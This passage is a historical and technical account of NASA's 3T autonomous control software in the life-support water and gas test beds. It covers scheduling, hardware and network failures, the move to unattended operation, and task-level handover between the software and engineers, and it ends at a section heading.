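Bonasso and colleagues called this their most rewarding experience of the project and took the engineer's request as proof that the test needed artificial intelligence. They also admitted that the task was "a simple scheduling problem". Almost any program could have sorted eight tubes once an hour, but 3T already read the pressures and controlled the air pumps, so the engineers had to add only the scheduler and one procedure.

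They also claimed that without the scheduler, the water team could not have kept the processor running after the first half of the test. Nobody ran the processor without it for comparison, but the claim is plausible because the staff were already falling behind. The obvious alternative was to put people back on shifts. If each clearing took, say, five minutes, 24 of them would take two hours a day, but somebody would still have had to be there every hour of the night.

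### When air was not enough

By the end of the last test configuration, the scheduler was clearing one of the eight tubes every hour, day and night, or each tube an average of three times a day. In a few tubes, even this no longer brought the pressure down.

The scheduler had no other remedy. In the simplified version above, a tube that stayed furthest over its maximum would get every turn while the others waited, although the real scheduler may have used the waiting times to prevent this. Staff again had to step in from time to time to clean a filter that trapped loose film and to release pressure through hand-operated valves along the tubes. Manual purging could also trigger a low-pressure shutdown, so the engineers had to add a way to hold off the shutdown.

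Better scheduling would not have helped at this stage, because the software could not turn those valves. Morse and colleagues listed low ammonia conversion and heavy maintenance as the tubular reactor's main problems, and were testing a replacement that supplied air to the bacteria through a membrane, without forming bubbles. NASA later used four reactors of this type in a water test from June 2013 to April 2014, which Meyer, Pensinger and colleagues describe in *Results of the Alternative Water Processor Test*.

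### New configurations and smaller beds

The water team also changed how the plant ran to learn different things from it. They planned five configurations by varying three settings: whether the plant treated waste water for two people or four, whether it ran for 24 hours a day or 18, and whether the evaporator's condensate went on to post-processing or back to the feed tank. For two people, they planned all four combinations of running time and condensate route. For four people, they planned only 24-hour operation with the condensate returning to the feed tank.

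Each configuration was to run until the water no longer met the drinking standard. In practice, that was when the carbon level in the water leaving the last of three ion exchange beds passed a set limit. The team was therefore measuring how long the beds lasted under different loads. Sending condensate back to the feed tank reduced the load.

The software had to change with the plant's configuration. For example, the evaporator's procedures had to send the same condensate to different places in different configurations. Both the four-person waste load and the 18-hour days required faster processing, and in both cases some of the permeate had to go back to the feed tank during the part of each cycle when it was saltiest.

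The team had expected each configuration to last 30 to 40 days, but with the original beds the first one might have taken three months. At that rate, all five would have taken fifteen months, but the test was planned for about a year. The team therefore cut the beds to a third of their original size for the restart in March 2001.

The five configurations took 282 days, an average of 56 each, whereas a third of three months is about 30 days. Either the smaller beds also lasted longer than expected or the team lost time to repairs and changeovers. Bonasso and colleagues do not give the length of each configuration.

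Three months was too long only because the team had a schedule to keep and four more configurations to try. Neither the plant nor the software had failed, and the software could have kept running the original beds for as long as they lasted.

The purpose changed again after the test itself ended, when the team returned the plant to its original configuration for Texas Tech University's antibiotic study.

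### The iodine in the crew's water

In the 91-day chamber test in 1997, a medical finding changed what counted as good drinking water. Pickering and Edeen (1998) report in *Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project Phase III Water Recovery System Operation* that a separate recovery system treated wash water, urine and moisture from the air, and supplied the crew's drinking water throughout the test.

NASA used iodine to purify the water, which at first contained 5 milligrams per litre, the customary level for space crews. Doctors monitored this crew closely because a participant in an earlier chamber test had developed a mild thyroid disorder afterwards, according to *Chamber Study Medical Care Overview*, a chapter in the volume edited by Lane and colleagues. After 30 days, the crew's levels of thyroid-stimulating hormone were two to four times higher than at the start. The body releases more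 of this hormone when the thyroid gland produces too little of its own hormones. The crew were also excreting 7 to 16 milligrams of iodine a day.

On day 35, staff removed the iodine with an anion-exchange resin, which traps negatively charged particles. Iodine in the crew's urine fell but stayed above its pre-test level until they left the chamber. *Physiological Effects of Iodinated Water on Thyroid Function*, another chapter in the same volume, reports that a later study ruled out contamination of the samples, which leaves a source other than the drinking water as the explanation for the extra iodine. NASA also began removing iodine from drinking water on the Space Shuttle in 1997, according to *Thyroid Status of Space Shuttle Crewmembers* (Smith, Zwart and colleagues, 2011).

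The 3T gas software did not control the water system, so people were not taking over from it. In 2004, Schreckenghost and colleagues used the episode as an example of how people reconfigure equipment because of what they learn during a mission. A controller that held the iodine at exactly 5 milligrams per litre would have worked as specified, but the thyroid tests showed that people had specified the wrong task.

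### Tuning by trial

Other changes came from experiments with the controls. In the gas test bed, engineers could try an idea by entering revised actions by hand before building it into the software. None of the papers describes a gas strategy both before and after tuning, so it is hard to judge how much the revisions helped.

In trials on the water test bed, engineers cut the interval between membrane cleanings from eight cycles to four. The trials went slowly because even the shorter interval lasted 18 hours. In eleven days, the engineers could have completed only seven rounds at the longer interval or fourteen at the shorter one.

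They also needed to know how many cleanings had taken place, so the control team wrote the cleaning detector. It checked the data that the skills broadcast every 15 seconds for the recirculation pump running backwards at a third of its normal speed, which indicated a cleaning. It then added a yes or no to the slower log. Without it, the reverse osmosis engineer would have had to search through days of sequencer records.

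More frequent cleaning kept the water quality steadier. A four-minute cleaning every 18 hours takes up less than half of one percent of the operating time. The engineers could not have chosen this interval in advance, though, because they did not yet know how quickly the membranes would get dirty.

### Editing procedures while the plant ran

The sequencer's design made it easy to act on these lessons. It was an interpreter, meaning it read its procedures from the library as it ran. When a task came up, it put a working copy of the relevant procedure on its agenda, so the next copy included any revision to the library.

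The procedure for pumping condensate out of the evaporator went through several such revisions. At first, it sent condensate to post-processing whenever reverse osmosis was not sending water there. The engineers then added two rules to deal with conditions in the plant. The procedure would pump whenever the condensate tank was full, to prevent an overflow, and would not pump when the water leaving post-processing was too conductive. Finally, because of the test plan, they changed how it handled a full tank in configurations where the condensate had to go back to the feed tank.

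When the engineers needed a completely new procedure, they first tested it in their own laboratory with "virtual skills", which were connected to a simulation instead of real pumps and valves. They then installed it in the running system. Testing this way could expose a mistake in the steps, but it was less likely to reveal a surprise such as the clogging, because a simulation includes only what its builders know about the plant.

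One new procedure corrected the measurement of carbon in the finished water. The post-processing skills calculated an average for the product tank, weighting each addition of water by its volume:

average carbon = sum of (carbon concentration × volume) ÷ total volume

Suppose the product tank holds 90 litres of water with an average of 0.40 milligrams of carbon per litre, and another 10 litres arrive with 0.90 milligrams per litre. Including them would raise the average to 0.45. But the software sent water with too much carbon back to the feed tank, so the product tank gained no volume and the calculated average stayed at 0.40.

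This hardly mattered early in the test, when periods of high carbon were rare and short, but the calculation became less accurate as the wicks and membranes aged. To correct the calculation, the software needed the amount of water that would have entered the tank.

The software could work out that volume from the flow rates of reverse osmosis and the evaporator. However, the skills for post-processing and reverse osmosis ran on different computer racks, so the post-processing skills could not read the flows they needed. The sequencer could read them, so the engineers wrote a procedure that took over the calculation while water was going back to the feed tank. Once the average fell below the allowed level, the sequencer directed the water to the product tank again and passed the updated figures back to the skills.

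The engineers could edit the displays in the same way. In the early months, test engineers often asked to see more information, such as how long reverse osmosis had been in its current phase. A control engineer could add this information to the main screen without affecting the control code.

### Why changes came under review

After the first month, the control engineers put their code under configuration control, a system in which people must agree on changes before making them. From then on, they discussed each change with the water team at a weekly meeting before installing it. Bonasso and colleagues do not explain why the engineers adopted this system.

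If they meant the first month of the full test, the review began in February 2001, at about the same time as unattended operation. With nobody at the console, a bad edit could do more harm before anyone noticed it. Edits could also affect the experiment, because the team was measuring how long the ion exchange beds lasted, and rerouting the condensate could alter the result. An edit to one subsystem could also send water to another that a different engineer looked after.

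A weekly meeting could delay a change by several days. The delay mattered little because the engineers often waited days or weeks to see whether a change to the plant had worked. The control engineers reported that the water team appreciated how quickly approved changes were implemented.

### Which interventions could better software have avoided?

Software can take over a job only if it has a reading that shows when the job is due, a device that can do it and a clear aim. Before anyone wrote the scheduler, the control system could already read the tube pressures and change the airflow, and everyone agreed that the tubes should stay open. Writing the scheduler earlier could have saved staff many of their night and weekend visits. The carbon calculation could also have been right from the start if its designers had expected long periods of rejected water.

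The membrane interval is a less clear case. A program could have tried several intervals and compared the results, but someone would first have had to specify how to weigh water quality against membrane wear and cleaning time. When people changed the bed sizes and test configurations, they were deciding what they wanted to find out. Better software could have made those changes easier to carry out, but people would still have had to decide that a three-month trial was too long and that an antibiotic study was worth another few months of operation.

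Designers cannot write a procedure for every surprise. In 2002, Schreckenghost and colleagues proposed that control software should at least recognise a situation that nobody anticipated. The shutdown for high tube pressure did something close to this, because it alerted people that a tube needed attention even though it could not clear the film. The original carbon calculation kept producing an average without any warning that it was leaving out more and more of the water.

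## What happened when the control software or its computers failed?

The rest of the control software kept working while the carbon average was going wrong, and the plant was not harmed. Other failures stopped the software. In the water test bed, these failures killed bacteria, ruined membranes and, for part of 2000, made the people who ran the plant lose confidence in the control engineers. Schreckenghost and colleagues mention computer, network and data faults in both test beds, but the detailed accounts come from the water test bed.

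### The failing power supply

In the spring of 2000, the water team was running only the biological processor and reverse osmosis. The skills for the biological processor ran on a rack of computer boards whose power supply began to fail, and the boards occasionally restarted. Each restart set the pump speeds to zero, so the bacteria stopped receiving feed water.

The bacteria could survive for only five or six hours after a reset if no one intervened. An engineer usually made the last check of the day at about 11 pm, and the laboratory staff came in at 4 or 5 am, so a reset soon after the last check could go unnoticed for almost that long. Bonasso and colleagues recall that staff arrived in the morning to find the colonies destroyed. After the first such failure, re-inoculating the processor took two weeks, and the team assigned people to watch the control system around the clock.

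Nobody knew why the processors had reset. Once the engineers restarted the software, it ran normally for days, which made it hard to tell a bad component from a programming error. Then the resets became more frequent over one weekend. The water team took both subsystems "off controls" and ran them by hand.

### Why manual operation seemed safer

Under manual control, each pump stayed at the speed a person had set, and no software adjusted it in response to the readings. People also had to notice any equipment failure. The water team accepted this because they thought the biological processor or reverse osmosis hardware was far less likely to fail than the control system.

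A calculation shows when that choice makes sense. Let *c* be the number of damaging failures the control system causes each month, *h* the number of dangerous hardware failures each month, and *s* the share of those hardware failures that the software catches in time.

damaging failures with the software = *c* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

damaging failures without it = *h*

The software reduces the total only if it prevents more failures than it causes, that is, if *s* × *h* is greater than *c*. In the spring of 2000, *c* was rising. The team thought *h* was small, so even software that caught every hardware failure would have prevented few of them. People were already on watch and could catch some of those failures, which further weakened the case for the software. The calculation leaves out labor, and reducing labor was the main reason for automating the plant.

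The control engineers replaced the power supply, and the new one was still working when they wrote their article in 2003. But the water team kept both subsystems on manual control for another two weeks. The team also kept the round-the-clock shifts until the software "caught" a failed pump in the part of the biological processor that held the coiled tubes. According to the article, this happened two weeks later, which probably means two weeks after the software resumed control, not after the repair.

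Those quiet weeks were decent evidence that the repair had worked. If the old power supply had been causing resets at random, on average once every four days, it would have had only about a 3% chance of running for two weeks without one. But how the software would respond when the plant's own equipment broke became clear only when the pump failed. That failure also showed that hardware failures were more likely than the team had supposed.

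A single pump failure is a small sample, and Bonasso and colleagues do not explain how the software detected it. If the pump was the cheap model discussed at the 1999 meeting, the software would have had to infer the failure from the pressure in the tubes.

The control engineers concluded that automation must last longer than the hardware it controls. Their own computers did not meet this standard, and the engineers had to replace almost all of them at some point. Failed disks and faulty memory were easy to find and repair, so they caused less trouble than the power supply.

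### How a bad packet damaged the plant

Computers on a network exchange data in small units called packets. About every six weeks, a corrupted packet reached the control system. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, trace these packets to the space center's wider network. Each one set off the same chain of events:

1. The bad data broke the sequencer, which stopped reading its messages.
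2. Unread messages piled up in the message server, the program that passed data between the parts of the control system. After about an hour, the server crashed.
3. The crash brought down every program connected to the server, including the skills and the displays that logged the data.
4. The circuit boards driving the pumps and valves kept their last settings, so any pump that was on stayed on.

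The sequencer normally decided what to do when a skill failed. When the sequencer failed, nothing above the skills could respond, and at first the skills did not check whether the sequencer was still running.

Someone looking at a display during the first hour might not have noticed anything wrong either, because the displays originally received their data only from the skills, which were still working. A display could sound an alarm if it lost its connection to the skills, but at night nobody was in the laboratory to hear it.

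Keeping the last settings was harmless if they suited continuous running, but on two occasions they did not. In one case, the software went down while the pump that sent condensate from the evaporator to post-processing was on. The software would normally have switched the pump off before the condensate tank was empty. Instead, the pump emptied the tank and then pushed air into the ion exchange beds, and staff had to shut down post-processing and repack the beds by hand.

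In the other case, the software had slowed the feed pump to adjust the water level in the gas-liquid separator. Reverse osmosis went on drawing water at its usual rate, faster than the slowed pump could replace it. This is a useful correction for a few minutes, but if it continues, the separator empties. When the separator ran dry, reverse osmosis pulled air into its membranes at high pressure and ruined them.

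Freed and colleagues write instead that the pump damaged the beds by draining the separator and then pushing air into them. The 2003 article is more convincing on this point, because the condensate tank fed post-processing directly, while water from the separator had to pass through reverse osmosis first. Pete Bonasso helped write both accounts, so the difference is more likely a mistake in retelling than a disagreement about what happened.

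Both accounts also say these failures "inevitably" happened between the last check at night and the staff's arrival about six hours later. One failure every six weeks would give eight or nine in a year. If eight failures were equally likely at any hour, the chance of all eight falling within those six hours would be about one in 65,000. Something on the network at night may have corrupted the packets. A simpler explanation is that people noticed a stopped sequencer during the day and restarted it before the server crashed, so only the night failures became memorable. Or the engineers may have been exaggerating out of frustration.

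The engineers could not control the space center's network, so they changed the skills to put their subsystems into a safe state if they lost contact with the sequencer. They made this change soon after restarting the test in March 2001 and reported no further damage from network failures.

### Errors in the code and failures around it

The packets came from outside the control system, but weaknesses in its software allowed a few bytes of bad data to ruin equipment. The sequencer could not discard a faulty message and carry on. The server accumulated unread messages until it crashed. The skills did not monitor the sequencer. Correcting any one of these weaknesses might have prevented the damage, so it would be misleading to call the two incidents simply network failures.

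The power supply failure was more clearly an equipment problem. Better code could not have kept the rack running without steady power, but a separate computer that detected stopped pumps and phoned someone might have saved the bacteria.

Power cuts to the whole building, which the engineers also could not control, stopped every pump but left the valves as they were. The danger was therefore that the bacteria would starve, not that a tank would run dry. By then, staff had learned to revive the colonies after the longest gap they expected, from the 11 pm check until the morning staff arrived. Bonasso and colleagues therefore considered the power cuts a minor problem. The software later recorded the plant's state, which made restarts shorter.

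Memory leaks were entirely errors in the code. A program leaks memory when it reserves memory for a job and does not release it afterwards. The control engineers found leaks in the skills, the sequencer and the programs that exchanged messages with them. They concluded that all the software they had written for the water laboratory leaked.

A small memory leak is easy to miss because it does no harm at first. The skills broadcast their data every 15 seconds. If a program lost one kilobyte with each broadcast, nobody would notice the half a megabyte lost in a two-hour test. But it would lose nearly 6 megabytes a day, and a computer with 128 megabytes to spare would run out after about three weeks. These figures are invented, but the engineers found that the effects appeared only after weeks of operation.

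The engineers recommended running new software for several days before delivery and measuring its memory use. A test that long can reveal a leak well before the computer runs short of memory, because memory use keeps rising when it should level off. The engineers do not report whether the leaks caused any shutdowns.

### Why intermittent faults were hard to trace

Programmers usually find an error by running a program until it fails, examining its state, adding some checks and running it again. In *A Suite of Tools for Debugging Distributed Autonomous Systems*, Kortenkamp, Simmons and colleagues (2002) give three reasons why this does not work well when several computers control physical equipment.

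Faults in the control software are hard to study, partly because the equipment depends on the programs and engineers often cannot pause them. In the water test bed, a long pause in the wrong place would have starved the bacteria. A fault also may not happen again under the same conditions, because small network delays change the order in which messages arrive. The resets in 2000 were also hard to study because days could pass between them.

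The remaining reason is that separate computers have no common clock. Suppose a pump stops at 10:00:03 and a reset follows at 10:00:04, each recorded by a different computer. If the second computer's clock is two seconds slow, it records the reset at 10:00:02, and engineers comparing the records could wrongly conclude that the reset stopped the pump.

Kortenkamp, Simmons and colleagues wrote tools to deal with some of these problems. Their logging software measured the difference between the computers' clocks, corrected the times and put all the records in one database. A second program then checked the records against rules supplied by an engineer, such as one for the evaporator that required air to be flowing whenever the blower had power. If the records broke a rule, the program reported when this happened and which readings were responsible.

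They tried the tools on data from the evaporator. The shorter version of their paper mentions several days of data, but the longer version says they recorded only a few hours. They deliberately changed some of the rules so that the program would have violations to report. The trial therefore showed that the program could find a broken rule in real data, but not that it could find a fault nobody knew about.

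One of the published violations also shows how hard it is to write a good rule. The rule required a certain temperature to rise whenever the heater was on, and the program reported a violation because the reading fell from 25 to 24 degrees in about a second. It is unclear whether this was one of the altered rules. A one-degree change could easily be sensor noise, and an engineer sent to the laboratory for every such dip would soon stop paying attention to the reports.

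The tools came too late to help with the worst failures. The timestamps in the published output correspond to 31 July 2001, if they follow the usual Unix convention. By then the engineers had replaced the power supply and protected the plant against lost messages.

### How the staff came to leave the plant unattended

Before the water test, the life-support teams had never had to decide whether to leave 3T unattended, because other equipment needed people on duty anyway. Schreckenghost and colleagues thought supervision from the engineers' offices was "too radical a change to be quickly accepted", so they first set out to show that the software could take over routine work.

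The control engineers' goal of 95% unattended operation raised the issue of failures, but it did not address their timing and length, which mattered more to the water team than the total. Over a year, the remaining 5% comes to 438 hours. That could include 73 stoppages of six hours each, and any one of them might kill the bacteria.

The resets gave the project manager good reason to refuse to leave the controls unattended overnight. She did not feel confident doing so while only the first two subsystems were running. 3T had already been controlling another biological water processor since the summer of 1999, in a test that lasted 450 days, but that experience was not enough to reassure her.

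In January 2001, all four subsystems entered the test. For the first two weeks, she allowed control engineers to monitor the plant remotely during the working week, but a member of the test team had to be in the building overnight and at weekends. At the end of the month, she allowed fully unattended operation, which lasted from February 2001 until the system stopped on 15 April 2002.

Freed and colleagues give a slower timetable, in which the life-support engineers accepted leaving the system unattended at night only after three months of operation. The 2003 article is closer to the events and gives more exact dates. It also mentions a three-month period, from January to March 2001, but says this was when test engineers particularly needed to be able to give the system manual commands. The later paper may have combined this period with the time before the engineers accepted unattended nights.

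According to the dates in the 2003 article, unattended operation began at least a month before the engineers protected the plant against a stopped sequencer. The manager was therefore trusting the software at night while a single bad packet could still leave the pumps running with nothing to control them. The beds were probably damaged around this time, because post-processing was only added in December 2000 and the new protection arrived in the spring of 2001.

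Even so, the team apparently did not go back to night shifts as it had in 2000. Bonasso and colleagues do not explain why, but during the resets nobody knew the cause, and the failures were becoming more frequent. After the packet failures, the engineers could identify the chain of events and change the skills to break it. Freed and colleagues believe that being able to make such changes easily helped build trust.

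According to Freed and colleagues, once the life-support engineers trusted the software, they rarely watched the plant while it was running, though they still used the logged data for their research. As a result, when something went wrong, they needed considerable time to work out what state the plant was in and what had happened before the failure.

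## Why hand over single tasks instead of switching the software off?

An engineer who had to step in also had to decide how much of the plant to take over. The simplest arrangement is a single switch between automatic and manual control. In 1998, *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, noted that many autonomous systems offered only that choice. The paper argued for adjustable autonomy, in which people can change the software's share of control while it runs. With task-level adjustable autonomy, a person takes over one task or device while the software keeps running the rest.

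Most of the interventions the engineers described concerned a small part of the plant, such as a drifting sensor, a spent wick or a clogged tube. Few gave anyone a reason to take over a whole test bed. Nobody counted the interventions, though, so this is based only on the examples the engineers chose to publish. If someone had switched off all the gas software to work on one sensor, people would have had to manage every gas transfer by hand until the job was finished. Switching off all the software in the water test bed would have left them with four subsystems to look after at once.

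This drawback would have come up often. According to Dorais and colleagues, the crew of the 1997 chamber test spent about an hour and a half a day on maintenance and repair, even with round-the-clock help from a control room. Much of that work didn't involve the gas software, but a base on Mars would have far more automatic equipment and less help.

Switching everything off would also have stopped the software's monitoring while somebody was changing the plant by hand. Warnings are especially useful then, because manual work can cause faults, such as a valve left open. When the software came back on, its record of the plant would have been out of date, a problem the designers of 3T had already encountered with robots.

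### From robot arms to life support

Some months before the gas software went into service, *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) described robots that do most of a job themselves while a person takes control for the difficult parts. When the person hands control back, they may have forgotten to secure a fastener or left a tool at a slightly different angle. The robot's stored picture of the world is then wrong, and its next movement could be dangerous.

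The remedy relied on 3T's event monitors, which were already separate from the skills that carry out actions. When a person took over a step, the sequencer gave the person instructions and activated only the monitor, which confirmed the person's action with the same code it would have used for the robot's. If the step involved a manual switch that sent no electrical signal, the robot could monitor the step with a camera instead.

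The paper illustrates this with a simulated robot on a space station. The robot has to pick up a light and stow it, but a person chooses to control the gripper for the pick-up. By mistake, the person commands the right arm, which closes on a fire extinguisher. The procedure does not advance, because the event monitor has not detected the left arm grasping the light. The person notices the mistake and commands the left arm. Once the monitor detects the grasp, the person lets the robot finish the job.

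The right arm is still holding the extinguisher. The designers had planned for this by adding a camera check of the other arms to the manual version of the grasping procedure, so the sequencer's memory is correct and the person can tell the robot to put the extinguisher away.

Such checks were practical because the person had taken over only one step. The software had to examine the arms after a grasp, but after an hour of manual control over the whole robot, it might have had to examine everything within reach. Designers still had to guess what a person might disturb, and Kortenkamp and colleagues acknowledged that they had to specify this carefully when writing each procedure.

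Switching everything off is a worse option in life support than in robotics. A robot arm can often hold still while people sort out a problem, but wheat and bacteria go on living and the crew go on breathing. Checking the equipment is easier, though, because a motorised valve reports its position over a wire, whereas a robot may have to search for a misplaced tool with a camera. It is harder to recover information that no single sensor shows, such as how far reverse osmosis has got through its cycle.

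By 1999, the 3T group had drawn a general rule from several such projects: design the machine and its software to run entirely on their own, then relax that requirement layer by layer, starting with the planner. This helps even when people are going to intervene, because a procedure written for fully automatic operation already includes the checks the software needs to track a person doing the same job.

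### Marking a task manual or automatic

Schreckenghost reported in 1999 that the gas test bed's software had an explicit setting for whether a task was manual or automatic, and that people could change it while the software was running.

In the robot work, a person could set the software to ask, before each basic action, whether the person or the robot should do it. Those questions would have been a nuisance in a plant that ran for months. Reverse osmosis in the water test bed completed a little over five cycles a day, and each purge of brine took five steps, so purges alone would have produced about 27 questions a day. The 1997 paper had already listed the ability to approve a group of tasks at once as a requirement. On the test beds, the software normally ran without asking, and people suspended the parts they needed to.

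Monitoring ran separately from control, so a person could stop a machine without silencing the alarm. If a single procedure read the oxygen level, sounded an alarm when it was too high and started a machine to remove the excess, anyone who suspended that procedure to stop the machine would also silence the alarm. In manual mode, the gas software kept giving cautions and warnings about what people were doing.

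Schreckenghost and colleagues explained in 2002 that continuous monitoring also kept the software's records up to date when people changed things by hand, which helped with the return to automatic control. This worked only for changes that a sensor could detect. For other changes, people could correct the sequencer's memory directly, if they remembered to.

A person could often change a set point or warning limit while the software ran, and get the desired result without taking over. An engineer who wanted less oxygen in a chamber could lower the oxygen set point and leave the valves and pumps to the software.

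When a person did need to suspend something, it could be anything from one procedure to every automatic command to a subsystem. In the water test bed, for example, Bonasso and colleagues changed only the low-pressure shutdown procedure, so that clearing tubes by hand wouldn't trigger a shutdown. While staff were working, the procedure still issued its warning but took no action.

The engineers made this change midway through the test, after the problem had appeared. The design let them suspend the software's control of single tasks, but they had not prepared every such suspension in advance. Someone had to write code for any they had not foreseen, and until then the practical choice might still have been to suspend much more of the software.

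### One subsystem at three levels

People could also choose how detailed a command to give. While building and testing the hardware, and for the first three months of 2001, the test engineers could command the water system at any level, from a single pump to a whole subsystem. They used interfaces that the control engineers had made to test their own code.

At the lowest level, an engineer commands one device, such as the outlet valve. Its settings are "pps" (for the post-processing system), "tank", "reject" and "off". The engineer chooses the setting and judges when it is safe to change it. The software moves the valve and confirms that it reached the new position. The published valve procedure does not check the pumps or the pressure. The subsystem's automatic shutdowns offer some protection if they are still active, but they respond only after a reading goes out of range.

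At the middle level, the engineer orders a purge and the sequencer runs the five-step procedure. It sets the two pumps, relieves the downstream pressure with the outlet valve, turns the process valve to let the brine out, and finally turns the outlet valve to "tank". Each turn of a valve uses the same small procedure as the single command. An engineer could send the five commands separately, but would have to remember the order, because the valve procedure would not stop anyone from opening the process valve before relieving the pressure. With the purge command, the software keeps the order and checks each step, and the engineer decides only when to purge. The timing matters because reverse osmosis concentrates the brine in the phase before the purge, so purging early would presumably send weaker brine to the evaporator and leave it with more water to remove.

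At the highest level, the engineer starts or stops the whole reverse osmosis subsystem. While it runs, the software takes it through each phase of the cycle, determines when to purge, cleans the membranes after the set number of cycles and monitors for dangerous readings. Stopping the subsystem ends all this automatic processing at once, much as the single switch the designers wanted to avoid would, but the other three subsystems stay automatic.

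The detailed commands gave people more freedom but less protection. An engineer testing a newly installed valve needs to move that valve alone, possibly to a setting that no procedure would choose. Someone restarting the plant after a repair usually wants the software to handle the details. Bonasso and colleagues stress commanding at all levels mainly for construction, testing and the early months, which fits this pattern, but they don't report how often people used each level.

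### When tasks share water

A person cannot always take over one task without affecting others, because the subsystems share tanks and flows. Suppose an engineer turns the reverse osmosis outlet valve to "reject" while the subsystem is sending permeate to post-processing. Under the rules that Bonasso and colleagues describe, the pressure at the post-processing inlet would fall, so the post-processing software would switch off the ultraviolet lamps and the oxygen concentrator. Meanwhile, the evaporator's software would start pumping condensate to post-processing because reverse osmosis was no longer supplying it. The pressure would then rise, and post-processing would start up again using the condensate.

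Stopping reverse osmosis altogether would have wider effects. The evaporator would run out of brine and then condensate, and post-processing would run out of water. Upstream, the gas-liquid separator would fill with nothing drawing from it, and the biological processor's software would slow the feed pump until it stopped. An engineer working on the membranes would then also have to consider how long the bacteria could go without feed.

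These connections make it harder to treat a task as self-contained, but they are also a reason not to switch everything off. With no software running, the engineer who turned the outlet valve would also have had to manage the lamps, the concentrator and the condensate. Dorais and colleagues made a similar argument about a Mars base, where running one machine might use energy that another needs later. They thought a crew should not have to work out all the consequences every time someone turned something on.

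Leaving the rest of the software running does harm when that software responds to a false signal, as it could while somebody was calibrating the oxygen analyser. In such a case, the person taking over the device also has to suspend every procedure that acts on its readings, or give those procedures another source of data. This is fairly easy when one sensor controls one machine, but harder in a subsystem like post-processing, whose software compared its inlet pressure with the state of pumps and valves in two other subsystems. Somebody has to know about those links or build them into the software.

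The water test bed was well suited to single-task handovers because its subsystems, which Bonasso and colleagues describe as "loosely coupled agents", seldom responded to one another. The handovers' success there is therefore weaker evidence that they would work in plants whose parts constantly compete for the same resource. The gas test bed was closer to such a plant, since the crew and the incinerator both needed the wheat's oxygen, but Schreckenghost's 1999 paper only lists the features for intervening there and does not follow any one handover from start to finish.

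A partial handover also depends on the remaining software working. When the failing power supply kept resetting the biological processor's pumps in 2000, the water team turned off automatic control for both subsystems that were running at the time. Suspending one procedure would have helped little, because nobody knew what was causing the resets or which tasks the software could still run safely. The designers never treated single-task control as a replacement for stopping everything. Schreckenghost's list for the gas test bed included interlocks that could suspend all control for safety.

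### People who rarely step in

The better the software worked, the less prepared people might be to take over from it. Schreckenghost and colleagues warned in 2002 that people who no longer did the routine work might know less about what the plant was doing and lose their skill at handling anomalies through lack of practice.

Using adjustable autonomy to save development effort makes this problem worse. Dorais and colleagues argued that software that can call for human help is simpler to design than software that must cope with everything, because a large part of the development effort would otherwise go into unlikely situations. This is sensible, but it leaves people with the rarest problems, which they have had the least chance to practise.

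Handing over single tasks also gives people more to keep track of. With one switch, everyone can see whether the software is in control. If one pump is manual, one shutdown is suspended and everything else is automatic, an engineer coming on duty has to learn this before doing anything. The engineer also has to choose a level for each command, and single-device commands require the most knowledge of the plant.

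The designers mainly responded by giving people better information. In the water test bed, each subsystem had a display that showed important readings, such as tank levels and pump speeds, on a diagram of the equipment. An engineer could click on a part to see its full name and other details, plot past readings, or open the specifications of the skills and operating notes by the lead control engineer. Staff could run these displays on their office computers.

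These displays at first received data only from the skills, so an engineer could see that a pump had stopped but not which procedure had stopped it, or why. Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted summaries that combined what the software had planned, what it had done, what effect it had intended and what had happened. The summaries also had to include past anomalies and how people or the software had dealt with them. Because nobody was watching most of the time, the software had to store this information as events occurred, even brief ones.

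The designers also wanted the displays to use the engineers' own terms. The control software might identify a device as "v0102" when everybody in the laboratory called it the blower valve. It might also have no name for a combination of pump and valve states that the engineers thought of as one operating mode. The designers therefore added labels for these combinations to the display software, although automatic control did not need them.

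A robot project had produced a more developed display of this kind. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, describes a checklist for a job that a robot arm and a person share, such as replacing a battery behind a protective cover. Each line lists an action, who is responsible for it, whether it has succeeded, and the predicted and actual states afterwards. If the cover should be open but the checklist shows it closed, the operator knows which step to check. A similar checklist could show an engineer returning to a life-support plant which tasks were still manual.

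The water team had little chance to try such combined displays. Bonasso and colleagues report two attempts. They included equipment readings in the messages about automatic tube clearings, and for two weeks near the end of the test they put information from the sequencer's log on the web. They concluded that engineers could use this information to trace problems remotely, as they already did with the log in the laboratory. But no important anomaly occurred in those two weeks, so they could not test whether the information would help someone who had not been following the plant understand a real failure.

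The other part of the answer was to notify engineers of events, because during both tests they had to interrupt their other work to check on the plant. Schreckenghost and colleagues designed a personal software assistant for each user, which would select which events to report and how to report them, based on that person's role, location and preferences. By 2002, a prototype supported the water laboratory's control engineers. It had three of the seven planned services, covering notification, the status of tasks and people's locations. It did not yet have the services for giving commands or for helping people return to interrupted work.

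If the software reports every minor event, people stop paying attention or get little else done, but if it reports only emergencies, they begin each one knowing nothing about the days before it. The designers thought people should sometimes hear about ordinary performance too, so that they could better judge what was abnormal. The software can also report only the kinds of events that have been defined for it. Users were eventually to be able to add temporary definitions, but they would have to suspect a problem before they knew what to define.

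None of this gives people practice. Bonasso and colleagues expected future users to forget how to work the control screens, and suggested interfaces that would let people discuss the plant's condition with the software. They would then have less to remember about the screens, but would still need to know how to repair the plant. The 2002 article treats the loss of skill as a critical concern, yet the tools it proposes mainly help people follow events, give commands and manage interruptions. The staff of the water test bed had to return to manual work on the clogged tubes near the end of the test, but they had been clearing tubes themselves only a few months earlier. Dorais and colleagues were considering a mission with a 619-day stay on Mars, during which a crew might go much longer without doing such a job.

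## How was the plant kept safe while control changed hands?

A crew member who was out of practice would also have to take over wherever the software had stopped. For example, the purge of brine from reverse osmosis has five steps. If an engineer suspended it after the fourth, brine would already be leaving the subsystem, but the outlet valve would still be at "reject", a setting the procedure uses only briefly to relieve pressure. The engineer would need to know that the valve still had to move, even though no equipment had failed.

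Returning to automatic control poses the opposite problem, because the software may resume in a state it did not create. Kortenkamp and colleagues had met this problem with robots and preferred planned handovers, in which the robot works until it needs a person, notifies them, and waits safely until they are ready.

A water plant often had to stop without advance planning, and a stopped pump in one subsystem could leave another without water. In the water test bed, ordinary control put the subsystems on standby when water stopped flowing between them. The engineers later added a timer that put each subsystem into a safe state if the sequencer failed.

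### How standby spread from reverse osmosis

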